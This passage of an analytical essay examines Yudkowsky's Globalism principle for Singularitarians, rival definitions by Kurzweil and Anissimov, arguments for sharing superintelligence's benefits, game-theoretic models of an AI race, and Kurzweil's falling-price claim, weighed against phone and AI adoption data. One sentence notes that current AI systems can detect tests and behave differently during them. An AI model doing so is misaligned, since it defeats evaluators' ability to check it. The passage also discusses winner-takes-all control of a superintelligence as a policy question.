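- Solidarity: creating a greater intelligence is a goal that all of humanity can share, since Yudkowsky thought the species could not put it off forever.
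- Intelligence: people should value intelligence above any ideology, Singularitarianism included, because better minds will find arguments that we have missed.
- Independence: each Singularitarian pursues the Singularity as a personal goal, and would carry on if all the others died in "a tragic trucking accident".
- Nonsuppression: Singularitarians don't try to block one another's technologies.

The Singularity principle excludes almost nobody. It covers both people who expect only very fast economic growth and people who expect the planet to be turned into tiny computers. Ultratechnology and Globalism are stricter, and Yudkowsky justified both on the grounds that outsiders might hijack the word. Ultratechnology excludes people who expect the Singularity to come through prophecy or ritual. He did not object to religious motives as long as they stayed out of the engineering.

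It is unclear how much authority the Principles had. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no particular right to define them, and when he recommended them to another Extropian in October 2000, he glanced through them and noticed that they needed revising. In his guide to the movement, Worley defined a Singularitarian as someone who advocates the Singularity and works to produce it. He left out Globalism and described the Principles as just Yudkowsky's ideas about how Singularitarians should be.

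Even so, the movement needed something like Globalism to work as Yudkowsky wanted. He illustrated Independence with three Singularitarians. Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. He argued that none of them owes the others gratitude or obedience, because all three are using one another to reach a goal each already has. The argument fails if Carol wants the Singularity only for herself, because Alice would then be paying for a Singularity that excludes her.

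### Globalism and the analogy with liberty

Yudkowsky began his account of Globalism by confidently rejecting the idea, held by some, that the first group to develop the key technology would control the universe while everyone else scraped a living or died. He argued that the differences between one human and another would be insignificant next to forces of that size, which he compared to a tidal wave washing across a pond. In March 1999, he had already told the Extropian list that the chance of some humans transcending with their selves intact while others died was "effectively zero".

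This argument is weak because a tidal wave treats everyone alike only for lack of goals, while a superintelligence would have goals, and its builders might choose them. A program powerful enough to remake the world could presumably also treat some people differently from others. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI that respected anyone's choices to respect everyone's, but that depends on whose choices its designers decide to count.

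But he called the prediction a personal opinion and didn't rest the definition on it. He accepted that a Singularitarian might look at the facts and conclude that the first group would win everything, so the definition had to work even if a private Singularity was possible.

Yudkowsky drew an analogy with the word "libertarian". A libertarian advocates liberty for a whole society. Someone who wants liberty only for himself might as well support a monarchy or dictatorship with himself in charge. Likewise, the "Singularity" in "Singularitarian" happens to the human race, so a person who advocates a private one is not a Singularitarian. He called such a person a "posthumanist".

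He insisted that this had nothing to do with altruism. Followers of Ayn Rand regard altruism as evil but are still libertarians. People who favour general liberty are libertarians whether they do so on principle, because it protects their own liberty, or because an astrologer told them to. He stressed this because a number of transhumanists held ethical theories based on self-interest, and he did not want his definition to exclude them from the movement. Privately, he thought those theories were part of an overreaction to communism.

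The libertarian analogy supports less than it seems to. Libertarians consider liberty good, so in advocating it for everyone they are advocating what they see as a benefit for everyone. The Singularity, however, could turn out well or badly, and Yudkowsky's definition covers people who expect it to kill everybody, a position with no libertarian equivalent.

Morality was also less absent than he claimed. His stated practical reason for making Globalism part of the definition was that critics would "correctly" call Singularitarians Nazis if people with private ambitions took over the word.

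### The definition applied to hard cases

Yudkowsky's first example of someone who fails the test is a person who thinks the first upload (the first human mind transferred to a computer) will win everything, and who wants to be that upload. He had encountered a similar view on the Extropian list in March 1999, when a member who signed as den Otter wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until they could transcend in person. Den Otter expected uploading never to become a mainstream technology. One or more laboratories would build expensive prototypes, and the Singularity would follow quickly. Den Otter therefore thought that getting rich was the most useful thing a transhuman organisation could do.

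In 1998 den Otter proposed a "Singularity Club" whose members would cooperate to improve their own chances of survival. In a later version of the plan, all the members would transcend at the same moment, because none of them could trust another to go first. This would give them equal chances but leave everyone else with none. A private Singularity is one wanted for oneself or one's own group, so the club fails Globalism just as the lone upload does. Yudkowsky also told den Otter that the plan was a bad bet even for an egoist, but the definition would exclude it even if it were a good one.

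Den Otter's motives did not disqualify him from being a Singularitarian. In September 1999 he gave the aim as infinite existence under the best possible conditions and the motive as enlightened self-interest, and a selfish Singularitarian could agree with both. Yudkowsky wrote that people could be "in it for the godhood" if they believed that godhood was available to everyone else as well. Two people with identical desires could therefore differ in whether they count as Singularitarians because they disagree about a factual question, whether many superintelligent beings can live safely side by side. A selfish Singularitarian who comes to believe that there is room for only one has to accept being left out or stop calling himself a Singularitarian.

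Someone who expects the Singularity to exterminate humanity and go on to better things also qualifies, provided he believes it will exterminate him too. Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously for himself. In a debate with den Otter in March 2000, he said that if the two of them were superintelligent minds, and an objective third mind decided that they needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide. He thought morality might consist of facts that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover. Under Solidarity, he named the deadly outcome a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and suggested that all humanity might still share it as a goal. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

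Den Otter warned Yudkowsky that talk of this kind would frighten people. Yudkowsky answered that humanity would have to face the risk from AI sooner or later, and that facing it early left less time for something else to kill everyone. This may be a good argument for taking the risk, but it doesn't show that other people have consented to it, and being willing to risk your own life doesn't entitle you to risk theirs.

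The hardest case is the person who believes that the first group to develop AI will control the universe. Yudkowsky admitted such people if they were willing to let a fellow Singularitarian develop it. If ten groups held this view, the first to finish would control everything, and the other nine would have accepted that in advance. But the outcome would still be unequal, and the billions of people outside the ten groups would not have agreed to it. The concession also extends only to fellow Singularitarians, so it is more a rule of fair play among competitors than a commitment to humanity.

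Yudkowsky noticed part of the problem. He wanted each member to be able to say that "your success counts as my success". The idea goes back to the announcement of the 1999 mailing list, where he wrote of a common interest in one another's efforts. He conceded that Globalism could not guarantee this without Nonsuppression. Yet Nonsuppression is only descriptive, so a person could reject it, sabotage a rival's project and still, strictly speaking, be a Singularitarian.

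### Shared fate, shared benefit and equal say

The four people Yudkowsky used as test cases all have some view about "everyone", but they don't mean the same thing by the word. "For all humanity" can express at least three requirements.

Shared fate requires Singularitarians to accept for themselves whatever happens to the rest of humanity, good or bad. Shared benefit sets a higher standard for the outcome, because everyone must be better off. Equal say requires that everyone's wishes count equally in what a superintelligence does.

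A Singularity could meet one of these requirements and fail another. A founder might use a superintelligence to cure every disease and make everyone rich, but keep sole command of it and refuse to live as one of its subjects. Everyone would benefit, but the founder would not share the common fate and nobody else would have a say. Equal say doesn't guarantee shared benefit either, because people with equal influence might choose something that hurts a minority. The table applies the requirements to the outcome each person is prepared to accept.

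| Person | Shared fate | Shared benefit | Equal say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first upload, or a club of uploads, who leave others behind | No | No | No |
| Someone who expects extinction for all, himself included | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who expects the first group to win everything, but would let a fellow Singularitarian be first | Yes, by Yudkowsky's test | No | No |
| An egoist who wants godhood for everyone | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
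| A founder who enriches everyone and keeps control | No | Yes | No |

Globalism requires only a shared fate. Yudkowsky summarized it as being willing to share whatever you expect to happen to the majority of humanity. The word "majority" leaves a gap, because someone willing to share the majority's fate could accept a Singularity that saved nine people in ten and killed the tenth. Yudkowsky probably didn't see this as a gap, since he thought the Singularity would affect all humans in the same way. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote "We win together, or lose together" in *One humanity, all in the same boat*, a protest against hostility on the Extropian list toward foreigners.

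Shared fate has some practical value, because builders who would suffer from their own mistakes have a strong reason to avoid them. But it gives little protection against builders who are sincerely wrong, and even less against those who would accept extinction. In 2016, Cannon explained that he rejected the label because the Singularity is a range of possible outcomes, neither good nor evil in itself, and he thought it would be immoral to advocate it without qualification. Yudkowsky had allowed Singularitarians to limit their advocacy to a particular kind of Singularity, so Cannon could have used the word with that qualification. But he was right that the word alone does not commit anyone to a good outcome.

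The hope that the Singularity will benefit everyone appears under Apotheosis. Yudkowsky described the best case as endless growth in intelligence and strength of character for every human being, without death. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he was working to end poverty, cruelty, illness and every other evil, permanently. This hope evidently motivated him, but he made it a descriptive principle and said it was not a promise. He accepted that it might be impossible, for instance because superintelligences had no reason to be fond of us, and he refused to hope for it if it conflicted with an objective good. It therefore couldn't be a condition of membership.

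The principle of Solidarity includes the claim that "the Singularity belongs to humanity". Yudkowsky made this claim in passing, while discussing whether technopagans, who mix computing with magic, should be allowed to help. He said they had the right to take part in the work because the Singularity was not the property of the Singularitarians. Although the claim sounds as if it gives everyone a say, he did not add a right to decide how the work should go or to stop it. Under Nonsuppression, he argued against letting governments ban or regulate the technologies involved.

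The closest he came to equal say was his remark that a Friendly AI might respect the choices of all sentient minds "without noticing shape or form". This concerns each person's freedom to run their own life and leaves open who decides matters that affect everyone. In the 2001 message he also wrote that an American programmer's happiness should weigh no more in his calculations than an Indian programmer's. That is a form of impartiality, but it still leaves the decision to the person doing the calculating.

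The difference between these requirements mattered when outsiders criticised the movement. The sociologist James Hughes wrote that the Singularity would elevate a technically skilled elite and most likely wipe out everybody else. In January 2002 Yudkowsky replied that the Principles, the Singularity Institute's publications and the reasons most members gave for joining all contradicted this. He could think of only two people who had said such things, and added that those who did, like den Otter, soon ended up on the margins. He was probably right about what most members wanted. But Globalism allows a Singularitarian to expect nearly what Hughes described, as long as he does not insist on being one of those who benefit.

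### Kurzweil's and Anissimov's definitions

Kurzweil dropped even the requirement of shared fate. His definition appears in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, and The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005) reproduces it. It requires only that a person understand the Singularity and reflect on their own life. He thought that truly understanding the Singularity inevitably changes how one sees life. A singularitarian in his sense need not even want the Singularity, which he called "neither utopian nor dystopian".

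By Kurzweil's standard, den Otter was a model singularitarian, having thought harder than most people do about what the Singularity meant for their own lives. Someone who dreaded the Singularity and hoped to prevent it would also qualify. The two definitions overlap less than one might expect from their use of the same word, since Yudkowsky's depends on what people do and what they are willing to accept for themselves, and Kurzweil's on what they have understood.

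Kurzweil expected great benefits, writing that "we" would gain power over our fates and live as long as we wanted, but his definition does not require a singularitarian to care how many people that includes. The rupture he predicted exists only for "unenhanced biological humanity", so he also expected different people to experience the Singularity differently, at least for a time. Yudkowsky had assumed that it would affect everyone alike.

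The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov wanted a stricter definition, covering only people who advocate the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky had been willing to include people who understood the Singularity as a drastic change brought about by faster technological progress, but Anissimov's definition excludes them. In a remark that Kurzweil quotes, Anissimov expected a more abrupt change, in which the first transhuman intelligence would start improving itself and cause a discontinuity that he couldn't begin to predict. His definition is no stricter about who benefits, however, and would include a person who wanted to be the only superintelligence in existence.

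LessWrong describes early Singularitarianism more generously than Yudkowsky defined it, as an activist stance aimed at creating a singularity "for the benefit of humanity as a whole". Yudkowsky did hope for this under Apotheosis, but he never made it a condition of being a Singularitarian.

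## The arguments for benefiting everyone

Yudkowsky hoped that the Singularity would make everyone better off, but he did not require other Singularitarians to share this hope. Between 2000 and 2004 he gave four main reasons, each independent of the others. He thought that a superintelligence would dwarf the differences between people, and that nobody's happiness counts for more than anybody else's. He also thought that people who could not ask for special treatment would all want the builders to include everyone, and that rival groups would have less to fight over if the builders did so.

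### A quintillion dollars of new wealth

In his December 2001 message about humanity being in the same boat, Yudkowsky answered the charge that the Singularity was a form of social Darwinism. He asked readers to suppose that the whole world is worth a quadrillion dollars (10¹⁵) and that "an egalitarian superintelligence" creates a quintillion dollars (10¹⁸) of new wealth. The old distribution of wealth would then be irrelevant. Likewise, he thought it hardly matters who has an IQ of 130 today and who has 90 if both can reach 180 in a few years.

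The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence will create far more wealth than exists today.
2. It will hand out this wealth without regard to who is rich or poor now.
3. Today's inequalities will therefore become negligible.

About 6.2 billion people were alive at the time, so an equal split gives each of them about $161 million. This reduces the ratio between the wealth of a person who had $1 billion and that of a person who had $1,000 from a million to about 7. But if the new wealth goes to people in proportion to what they already own, every fortune grows 1,001-fold and the ratio stays at a million. The table also covers mixed cases, in which the superintelligence splits part of the new wealth equally and the rest in proportion to existing wealth.

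| Part split equally | Person who had $1,000 | Person who had $1 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $1 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | $2.6 million | $991 billion | about 381,000 |
| 50% | $81 million | $501 billion | about 6,200 |
| 99% | $160 million | $11 billion | about 70 |
| All | $161 million | $1.16 billion | about 7 |

Sharing 1 percent equally would make everyone a millionaire, but removing the old inequalities would require sharing nearly all of it equally. If none were shared equally, people who own nothing would still own nothing. The conclusion therefore depends on the second premise, which Yudkowsky built into the example by calling the superintelligence egalitarian. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, saw this difficulty and replied the same day that better technology would not be enough unless its developers committed themselves in advance to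 the good of all humanity.

Others drew different conclusions from the same enormous scale. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) quotes a 1993 interview in which Moravec called the social and economic effects of robots "largely irrelevant", because robots would leave people behind like the second stage of a rocket. Lee Daniel Crocker, replying to Yudkowsky's message, expected technology to increase human differences until people split into separate species.

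Yudkowsky held the second premise because he expected the Singularity to be unaffected by the factional fights that people spend so much time on. But a machine that ignored these fights might also leave existing property rights alone, and the new wealth would then go to whoever owned the machines.

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would remove a limit on inequality. Until now, capital has needed workers to use it. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as capital accumulates, its returns fall and wages rise. They argue that this would stop once robots could do all the work. Income would then depend on how much capital people own, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Even if everyone saved and invested equally well after full automation, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from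 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person gets everything), might settle at about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63. In practice, they expect the rich to save more and earn better returns, so inequality would keep growing unless governments taxed capital heavily worldwide.

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks they go too far. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that workers' share of income falls to zero only under extreme assumptions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or the return on capital must stay high enough to attract new savings forever. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Capital's share might therefore rise to 60 or 70 percent and stop there, and in the meantime a tax on capital would hurt workers. This is a good reason to doubt that workers' share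 will fall to zero, though not to expect equality.

A Singularitarian's better reply is to give up equality and defend the weaker claim that everyone will be much richer. The blogger Scott Alexander has done roughly this. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he doubts that a superintelligence would level out human inequalities by itself, because companies and governments have every reason to make their AIs obey them. He finds it more likely that voters would tax the rich once the economy no longer depended on them. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he argues that even if a few oligarchs captured nearly everything, ordinary charity from them would leave everyone else rich. He later conceded, in *Open Thread 415*, that having a permanently richer neighbour might still bother people.

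The reply is plausible as arithmetic, since the table shows how little sharing it takes to end poverty, but somebody still has to do the sharing. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* makes a similar point about a scenario in which people receive claims to other galaxies and the wealthy buy them up. The inequality there becomes permanent because whoever sets the rules chooses to let people sell their claims.

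### Whose happiness counts

In the same message, Yudkowsky argued on moral grounds that the happiness of an American programmer and an Indian one should count equally, because they are the same kind of entity and so neither has greater intrinsic worth. This impartiality would justify the egalitarian goal that the wealth example assumed.

He asked readers to post "Me too!" if they agreed, and two days later Yudkowsky thanked 23 people by name, including Max More. Mike Linksvayer, one of the 23, advised anyone worked up about threats to the homeland to go outside and look at the stars.

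The premise has a long history in philosophy. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick held it to be self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. He also admitted that he couldn't refute an egoist who declined to take up that point of view. Yudkowsky's appeal to a "cosmic perspective" similarly supports counting everyone's good equally, but it can't refute an egoist who declines to adopt that perspective.

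A member who signed as cryofan wrote a hostile reply. He asked whether a stranger from down the street could live for free in a house that two other people had bought, because he too is an evolved biological organism. He thought American programmers had a claim to the country's jobs that Indian programmers lacked, because their ancestors had built up the country and left them a share in it. The objection is serious because people can be equal in worth and still have unequal claims, since claims also arise from work, inheritance and promises.

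Bernard Williams made a deeper objection in his 1976 essay "Persons, Character and Morality". He discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man first has to work out that morality permits him to prefer her, Williams wrote, he has had "one thought too many". Williams held that people's attachments are part of what gives them a reason to live at all, and that it is unreasonable to expect people to set them aside whenever an impartial calculation weighs against them.

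Williams's argument that a husband may put his wife first is convincing, but it applies less well to judges, who should not decide lawsuits in their wives' favour. Someone who sets the goals of a superintelligence is more like a judge, with power over billions of strangers who did not choose to give it. This also answers much of cryofan's complaint. Building a house does not normally endanger the rest of the street, whereas the builders of a superintelligence put everyone at risk, and people who bear the risk of a project have some claim on what it produces, though how large a claim is harder to say. A government official could still reply that their first duty is to citizens.

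Even if we accept impartiality, it does not quite support a Singularity for all humanity. Giving everyone's happiness equal weight could still mean very unequal shares of resources, if some people get more happiness from the same amount. It is also hard to limit the argument to humans. Yudkowsky grew up on science fiction that taught tolerance of aliens "whether they had hands or tentacles", and in the message he counted uploads and AIs as on our side. If machines can be happy, and can be far happier than people while using fewer resources, an impartial calculation might favour filling the world with machines. To rule this out, a defender of humanity has to give people some special protection, perhaps because they are already here and have lives to lose.

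### Dennis and the al-Qaeda programmers

Sidgwick's egoist could dismiss both of these arguments. A few years later, Yudkowsky (2004) tried one that starts from what people want for themselves. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He expected readers to object that people disagree about what is fair. To represent them, he invented a man called Dennis who thinks it is fair that he should own the world outright.

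Yudkowsky addressed his answer mainly to people other than Dennis. He imagined that you can advise the programmers, but that they will delete your name from the advice before reading it, so you can't tell them to give the world to you. You presumably wouldn't want them to listen to Dennis, so even a completely selfish person should advise them to ignore claims like his. Yudkowsky added that nobody had yet made such a claim on their own behalf, and that objectors always spoke for some hypothetical Dennis.

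He developed the idea while answering a question people occasionally asked him about what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. His short answer was that they would probably fail the way anybody else would, and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an instead of tiny smiley faces. He worried more about well-meaning university researchers, who were much more likely to build one first. But then he imagined terrorists who were brilliant enough to solve the technical problems and afraid of making a moral mistake that would ruin the future of Islam.

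One of these terrorists asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, so that even he could not ruin that future. Another proposes telling him to follow the Qur'an, but he would never agree to it. They need advice he could accept, and the best way to persuade him is to point out that he would want them to follow it too. So they advise him not to trust his present opinions, and to work from what he would think if he knew more and had thought for longer. Since they can't get him to include only Muslims, they advise him to include the whole world. They ought to take this advice themselves. Yudkowsky said he had arrived at his own plan in the same way, by asking what he would tell the terrorists.

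This resembles the "veil of ignorance" in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though it is less demanding. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Because any of them might turn out to be the worst off, he argued, they would choose equal basic liberties and allow inequalities of wealth only where these helped the worst-off group. Yudkowsky's advisers, however, know who they are and only have to leave their names out. That matches a weaker requirement in Rawls's book, that principles must not contain proper names or descriptions rigged to pick out particular people. Rawls used this requirement to exclude what he called first-person dictatorship, the principle that everyone should serve my interests, which is Dennis's position.

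The difference matters when someone expects to build the first superintelligence. They can advise that whoever builds it first should do as they please with it, which names nobody and applies to everyone equally. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, this rule would be a terrible gamble because you would almost certainly be one of the losers, but a founder well ahead of the competition knows their own odds are better.

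The chance of winning that would justify gambling on total victory depends on how much the founder values extra wealth. In the wealth example, an equal split gives each person $161 million, while winning everything gives the founder $1 quintillion. Suppose the founder has $1,000 and will keep only that if a rival wins. If every dollar counts the same, gambling is better at any odds above one in 6.2 billion. If every doubling of wealth counts the same, the equal split brings about 17 doublings and total victory about 50, so gambling is better only if the chance of winning is more than about 35 percent. That chance would have to be higher still if losing meant death. The argument therefore works quite well on selfish people who are uncertain of winning and would be satisfied with a good life, but it does very little to persuade a leader who is confident or wants power for its own sake.

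The agreement between Yudkowsky and the terrorists is also odd. They accept the plan partly because they expect a wiser humanity to convert to Islam, which he did not expect at all. He wrote that he would not want them to find out that "we'll all end up as atheists", in case they were tempted to meddle. At least one side will be badly disappointed, and the agreement holds only while neither side knows which. Both sides keep to it because they fear that they themselves might be wrong. Yudkowsky gave his terrorists a good deal of this fear, but real fanatics are not known for having it.

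### Less to fight over

Yudkowsky said his 2004 proposal was partly meant to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how the AI starts out. If the first superintelligence will serve only its makers, everyone else has a reason to race against them, sabotage them or go to war. If it will serve everyone regardless of who builds it, people have less to gain from building it first and less to fear if someone else does.

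Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning about rival technologies in the Principles. He supposed that for every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably another who feels the reverse. If each tries to suppress the other's work, both lose. He compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

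Yudkowsky was unsure how far the argument from peace applied. He imagined removing all the projects run by people like Dennis, and those too careless to worry about their own mistakes, and asked whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. "I honestly don't know", he wrote, but he thought they could at least agree not to care until they found out.

Two projects that both intend to serve everyone might well disagree about whether "everyone" includes infants or chimpanzees, or about how to combine conflicting wishes. Yudkowsky conceded that under his own proposal, a selfish 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. A group that expected to be in the minority would have a reason to fight even though the plan counted its members equally. So to avoid conflict, rivals need goals that are similar in some detail, not just a shared wish to benefit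 humanity.

Recent work on international competition gives a better idea of the other conditions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control. Let s = 0.85 be its chance of staying safe, P a state's chance of winning when both do the same thing, and B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures technological uncertainty. A state does better to pause, if its rival is also pausing, when

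C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

It does better to pause even against a rival that is racing when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For two evenly matched states (P = 0.5) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), these formulas give the following thresholds.

| Winner's advantage W | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
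| 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.96 |

In this model, a credible plan to include everyone could make a mutual pause easier to sustain by lowering W, as the table shows. When the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable only if both states think losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as winning would be good. At W = 0.3, it is stable even if they think losing control is no worse than getting nothing. But over the wide range between the two thresholds, a mutual race is also stable, so each state will pause only if it can rely on the other to do the same.

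The model also assumes that governments care about how well they do, not how far ahead they are. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. If a treaty gives both sides the same extra capability x, each side's security changes by (1 − ψ)x. When ψ is 1, neither side gains, and when ψ is greater than 1, both become less secure and would rather refuse the extra capability. A state that pauses alone is always worse off, so both keep racing and neglect safety.

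This is the hardest objection to the argument from peace, because it would apply even if everyone believed the promise to share. Its strength depends on leaving catastrophe out of the calculation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves it out because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a more distant one. If governments came to see both dangers as close, their situation would be more like the one Roussel and colleagues describe. At present, some leaders clearly think mostly about winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

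What the winner shares also matters. Clare, Manning and Dennis's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. A country that receives a share of the profits may become rich and still be at the mercy of the country that controls the AI. Access to the systems, or to the resources for building them, would reduce the winner's advantage more, but a government worried about losing its lead is least likely to share these.

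Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help keep the peace. Abundance might remove scarcity as a cause of war, and AI might help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments. But AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and estimates of its abilities are often wrong. They also expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, so a rival would have to check the AI's goals as well as its power. The rival would have to do this before the race ended, because a winner with a decisive advantage might no longer need anyone's agreement. Checking goals would be difficult with today's systems, which can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

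## Kurzweil's claim that falling prices will spread the benefits

Kurzweil thought markets would spread most of the Singularity's benefits, because the things people need would become so cheap that even the poor could buy them. If he is right, the Singularity could make everyone better off even if the people who bring it about care only about profit.

### How a luxury becomes nearly free

Jaron Lanier and others had called it "terrifying" that the rich might gain advantages that nobody else could have. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, answered that every information technology goes through four stages:

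1. It works badly, and only an elite can afford it.
2. It works a little better and is merely expensive.
3. It works well and is inexpensive.
4. It works extremely well and is almost free.

The rich therefore pay for the product while it still works badly. Kurzweil's favourite example was the mobile phone, which in 2005 he placed between the last two stages. Ten years earlier, a portable phone in a film had marked its owner as wealthy, powerful or both.

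Kurzweil attributes falling prices to the law of accelerating returns. In a Q&A about the book, he said that information technology gets 50 percent cheaper every year and that this rate will increase. He estimated that in 2005 a technology took ten years to go from an expensive first version to a cheap, widely adopted one, and he expected this lag to shrink to five years by 2015 and to two or three by 2025.

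A little arithmetic shows what this requires. Suppose the price falls by a fraction f each year, and a rich buyer can spend R times as much as a poor one. The poor buyer then has to wait

t = ln R / −ln(1 − f) years

longer than the rich one. The table gives the wait when R is 1,000.

| Yearly fall in price | Extra wait for the poorer buyer |
|---|---|
| 94% | 2.5 years |
| 75% | 5 years |
| 50% | 10 years |
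| 35% | 16 years |
| 20% | 31 years |
| 3% | 227 years |
| None | Forever |

A yearly price fall of 50 percent is consistent with Kurzweil's ten-year lag. For the lag to shrink to two or three years by 2025, prices would have had to fall by about 94 percent a year, far faster than computing prices have fallen. Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a review of Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reports that a dollar bought about 12 million computations a second in 2005 and about 48 billion by 2024, which means the price fell by roughly 35 percent a year. At that rate, the lag would have grown to 16 years if price alone determined it.

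A slower fall would only delay the benefits. Whether they reach everyone depends on four further assumptions:

- The good behaves like information technology, so its price keeps falling quickly.
- Sellers earn more by selling to everyone than by selling to a few.
- People who get the good late suffer no lasting harm from the wait.
- Having the product is what matters, more than owning the company that makes it or having a say in how people use it.

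### Phones, the internet and AI

Joseph Ting, an adjunct professor at an Australian school of public health, wrote to Kurzweil that he feared an elite would dominate the Singularity, with enhanced people outdoing, outliving and perhaps exploiting those who could not afford enhancement. Kurzweil replied that only the wealthy could afford mobile phones fifteen years earlier, and that the world now had about six billion of them, including about a billion smartphones (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014, *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*).

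Ting accepted the phone example but used it against Kurzweil. The average buyer in sub-Saharan Africa got a cheaper model than the latest iPhone, perhaps one that could not connect to the internet, and the local network might be slow. He expected that the best and cheapest human enhancements would likewise both improve, but that a wide gap would remain between them. Kurzweil's own figures support both arguments, since billions of people had phones but five out of six of those phones were not smartphones.

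The internet has spread about as impressively. Roughly one person in six used it when Kurzweil's book came out. In November 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that six billion people, about three quarters of humanity, were online and 2.2 billion were not. But the share online was 94 percent in high-income countries and 23 percent in low-income ones, more than thirty years after the Web opened to the public. The lag for the poorest countries is therefore already several times what Kurzweil expected.

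Kurzweil told VentureBeat that a girl in Africa with a $30 smartphone has access to the world's knowledge. In 2025 the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, was still trying to get manufacturers to produce a $30 smartphone. It estimated that up to 1.6 billion more people could afford a smartphone at that price.

AI chatbots are a better test of whether price is the main obstacle, because ChatGPT was free from the day it launched in November 2022. Less than four years later, in September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven. Some of everyone else use a rival service, but many lack a suitable device, lack a good connection, can't read, or live under a government that doesn't permit the service, and making a chatbot free doesn't remove any of these obstacles.

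Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25 percent of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14 percent in the Global South. The gap had widened slightly in six months. Income does not explain all of the variation, since the share was 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 28 percent in the United States.

### Why sellers might stop serving the poor

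Defenders of the market argue that companies will want to reach everyone because selling only to an elite is unprofitable. In proceedings published by openparliament.ca, a speaker made this argument to Canadian legislators, saying that the makers of cars, radios, computers and phones had strong reasons to lower their prices until most people could afford them.

OpenAI's business partly supports Kurzweil's claim. In early 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers, so about one user in eighteen paid. OpenAI had begun showing advertisements to some of the rest, and within six weeks the trial was earning money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. But business customers already brought in over 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and the company expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year.

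Sellers profit from serving everyone when they can produce another unit cheaply. When production capacity is short, they earn more by serving whoever pays most. This is now happening with the kinds of memory chip used in both AI data centres and phones, Kurzweil's example. According to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*, AI orders and long-term contracts take up about half of the available memory production, and some cloud companies have secured supplies into 2030 and 2031. The market researcher IDC (2026) found in August that memory costs had more than quadrupled in a year.

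Cheap phones are becoming scarcer as a result. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025 and that IDC expects them to ship about 180 million in 2027. These phones' share of the market would fall from 42 to 19 percent. IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, about 50 percent more than the 2025 price implied by its growth figures.

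The shortage hits the poor hardest. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Smartphone Shipments to Hit Decade Low This Year Amid Memory Crisis* reports that phones under $150 made up as much as 60 percent of the market in Africa. IDC expects shipments to fall by 20 percent in the Middle East and Africa in 2027 and by 3 percent in the United States.

T3's *The days of cheap phones "is over"* quotes IDC as saying that the era of the cheap smartphone "is not pausing. It is over." That may be too gloomy, since IDC itself thinks supply could improve from the second half of 2028, another forecaster expects total shipments to fall only half as much, and people can keep their old phones or buy used ones. A few bad years would not refute a century-long trend in computing, but they do weaken Kurzweil's claim that the trend runs smoothly through war, peace and depression. Progress towards the Singularity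 itself also made cheap phones, his best example, more expensive, because companies building AI outbid the phones' makers.

### Energy, land and medicines

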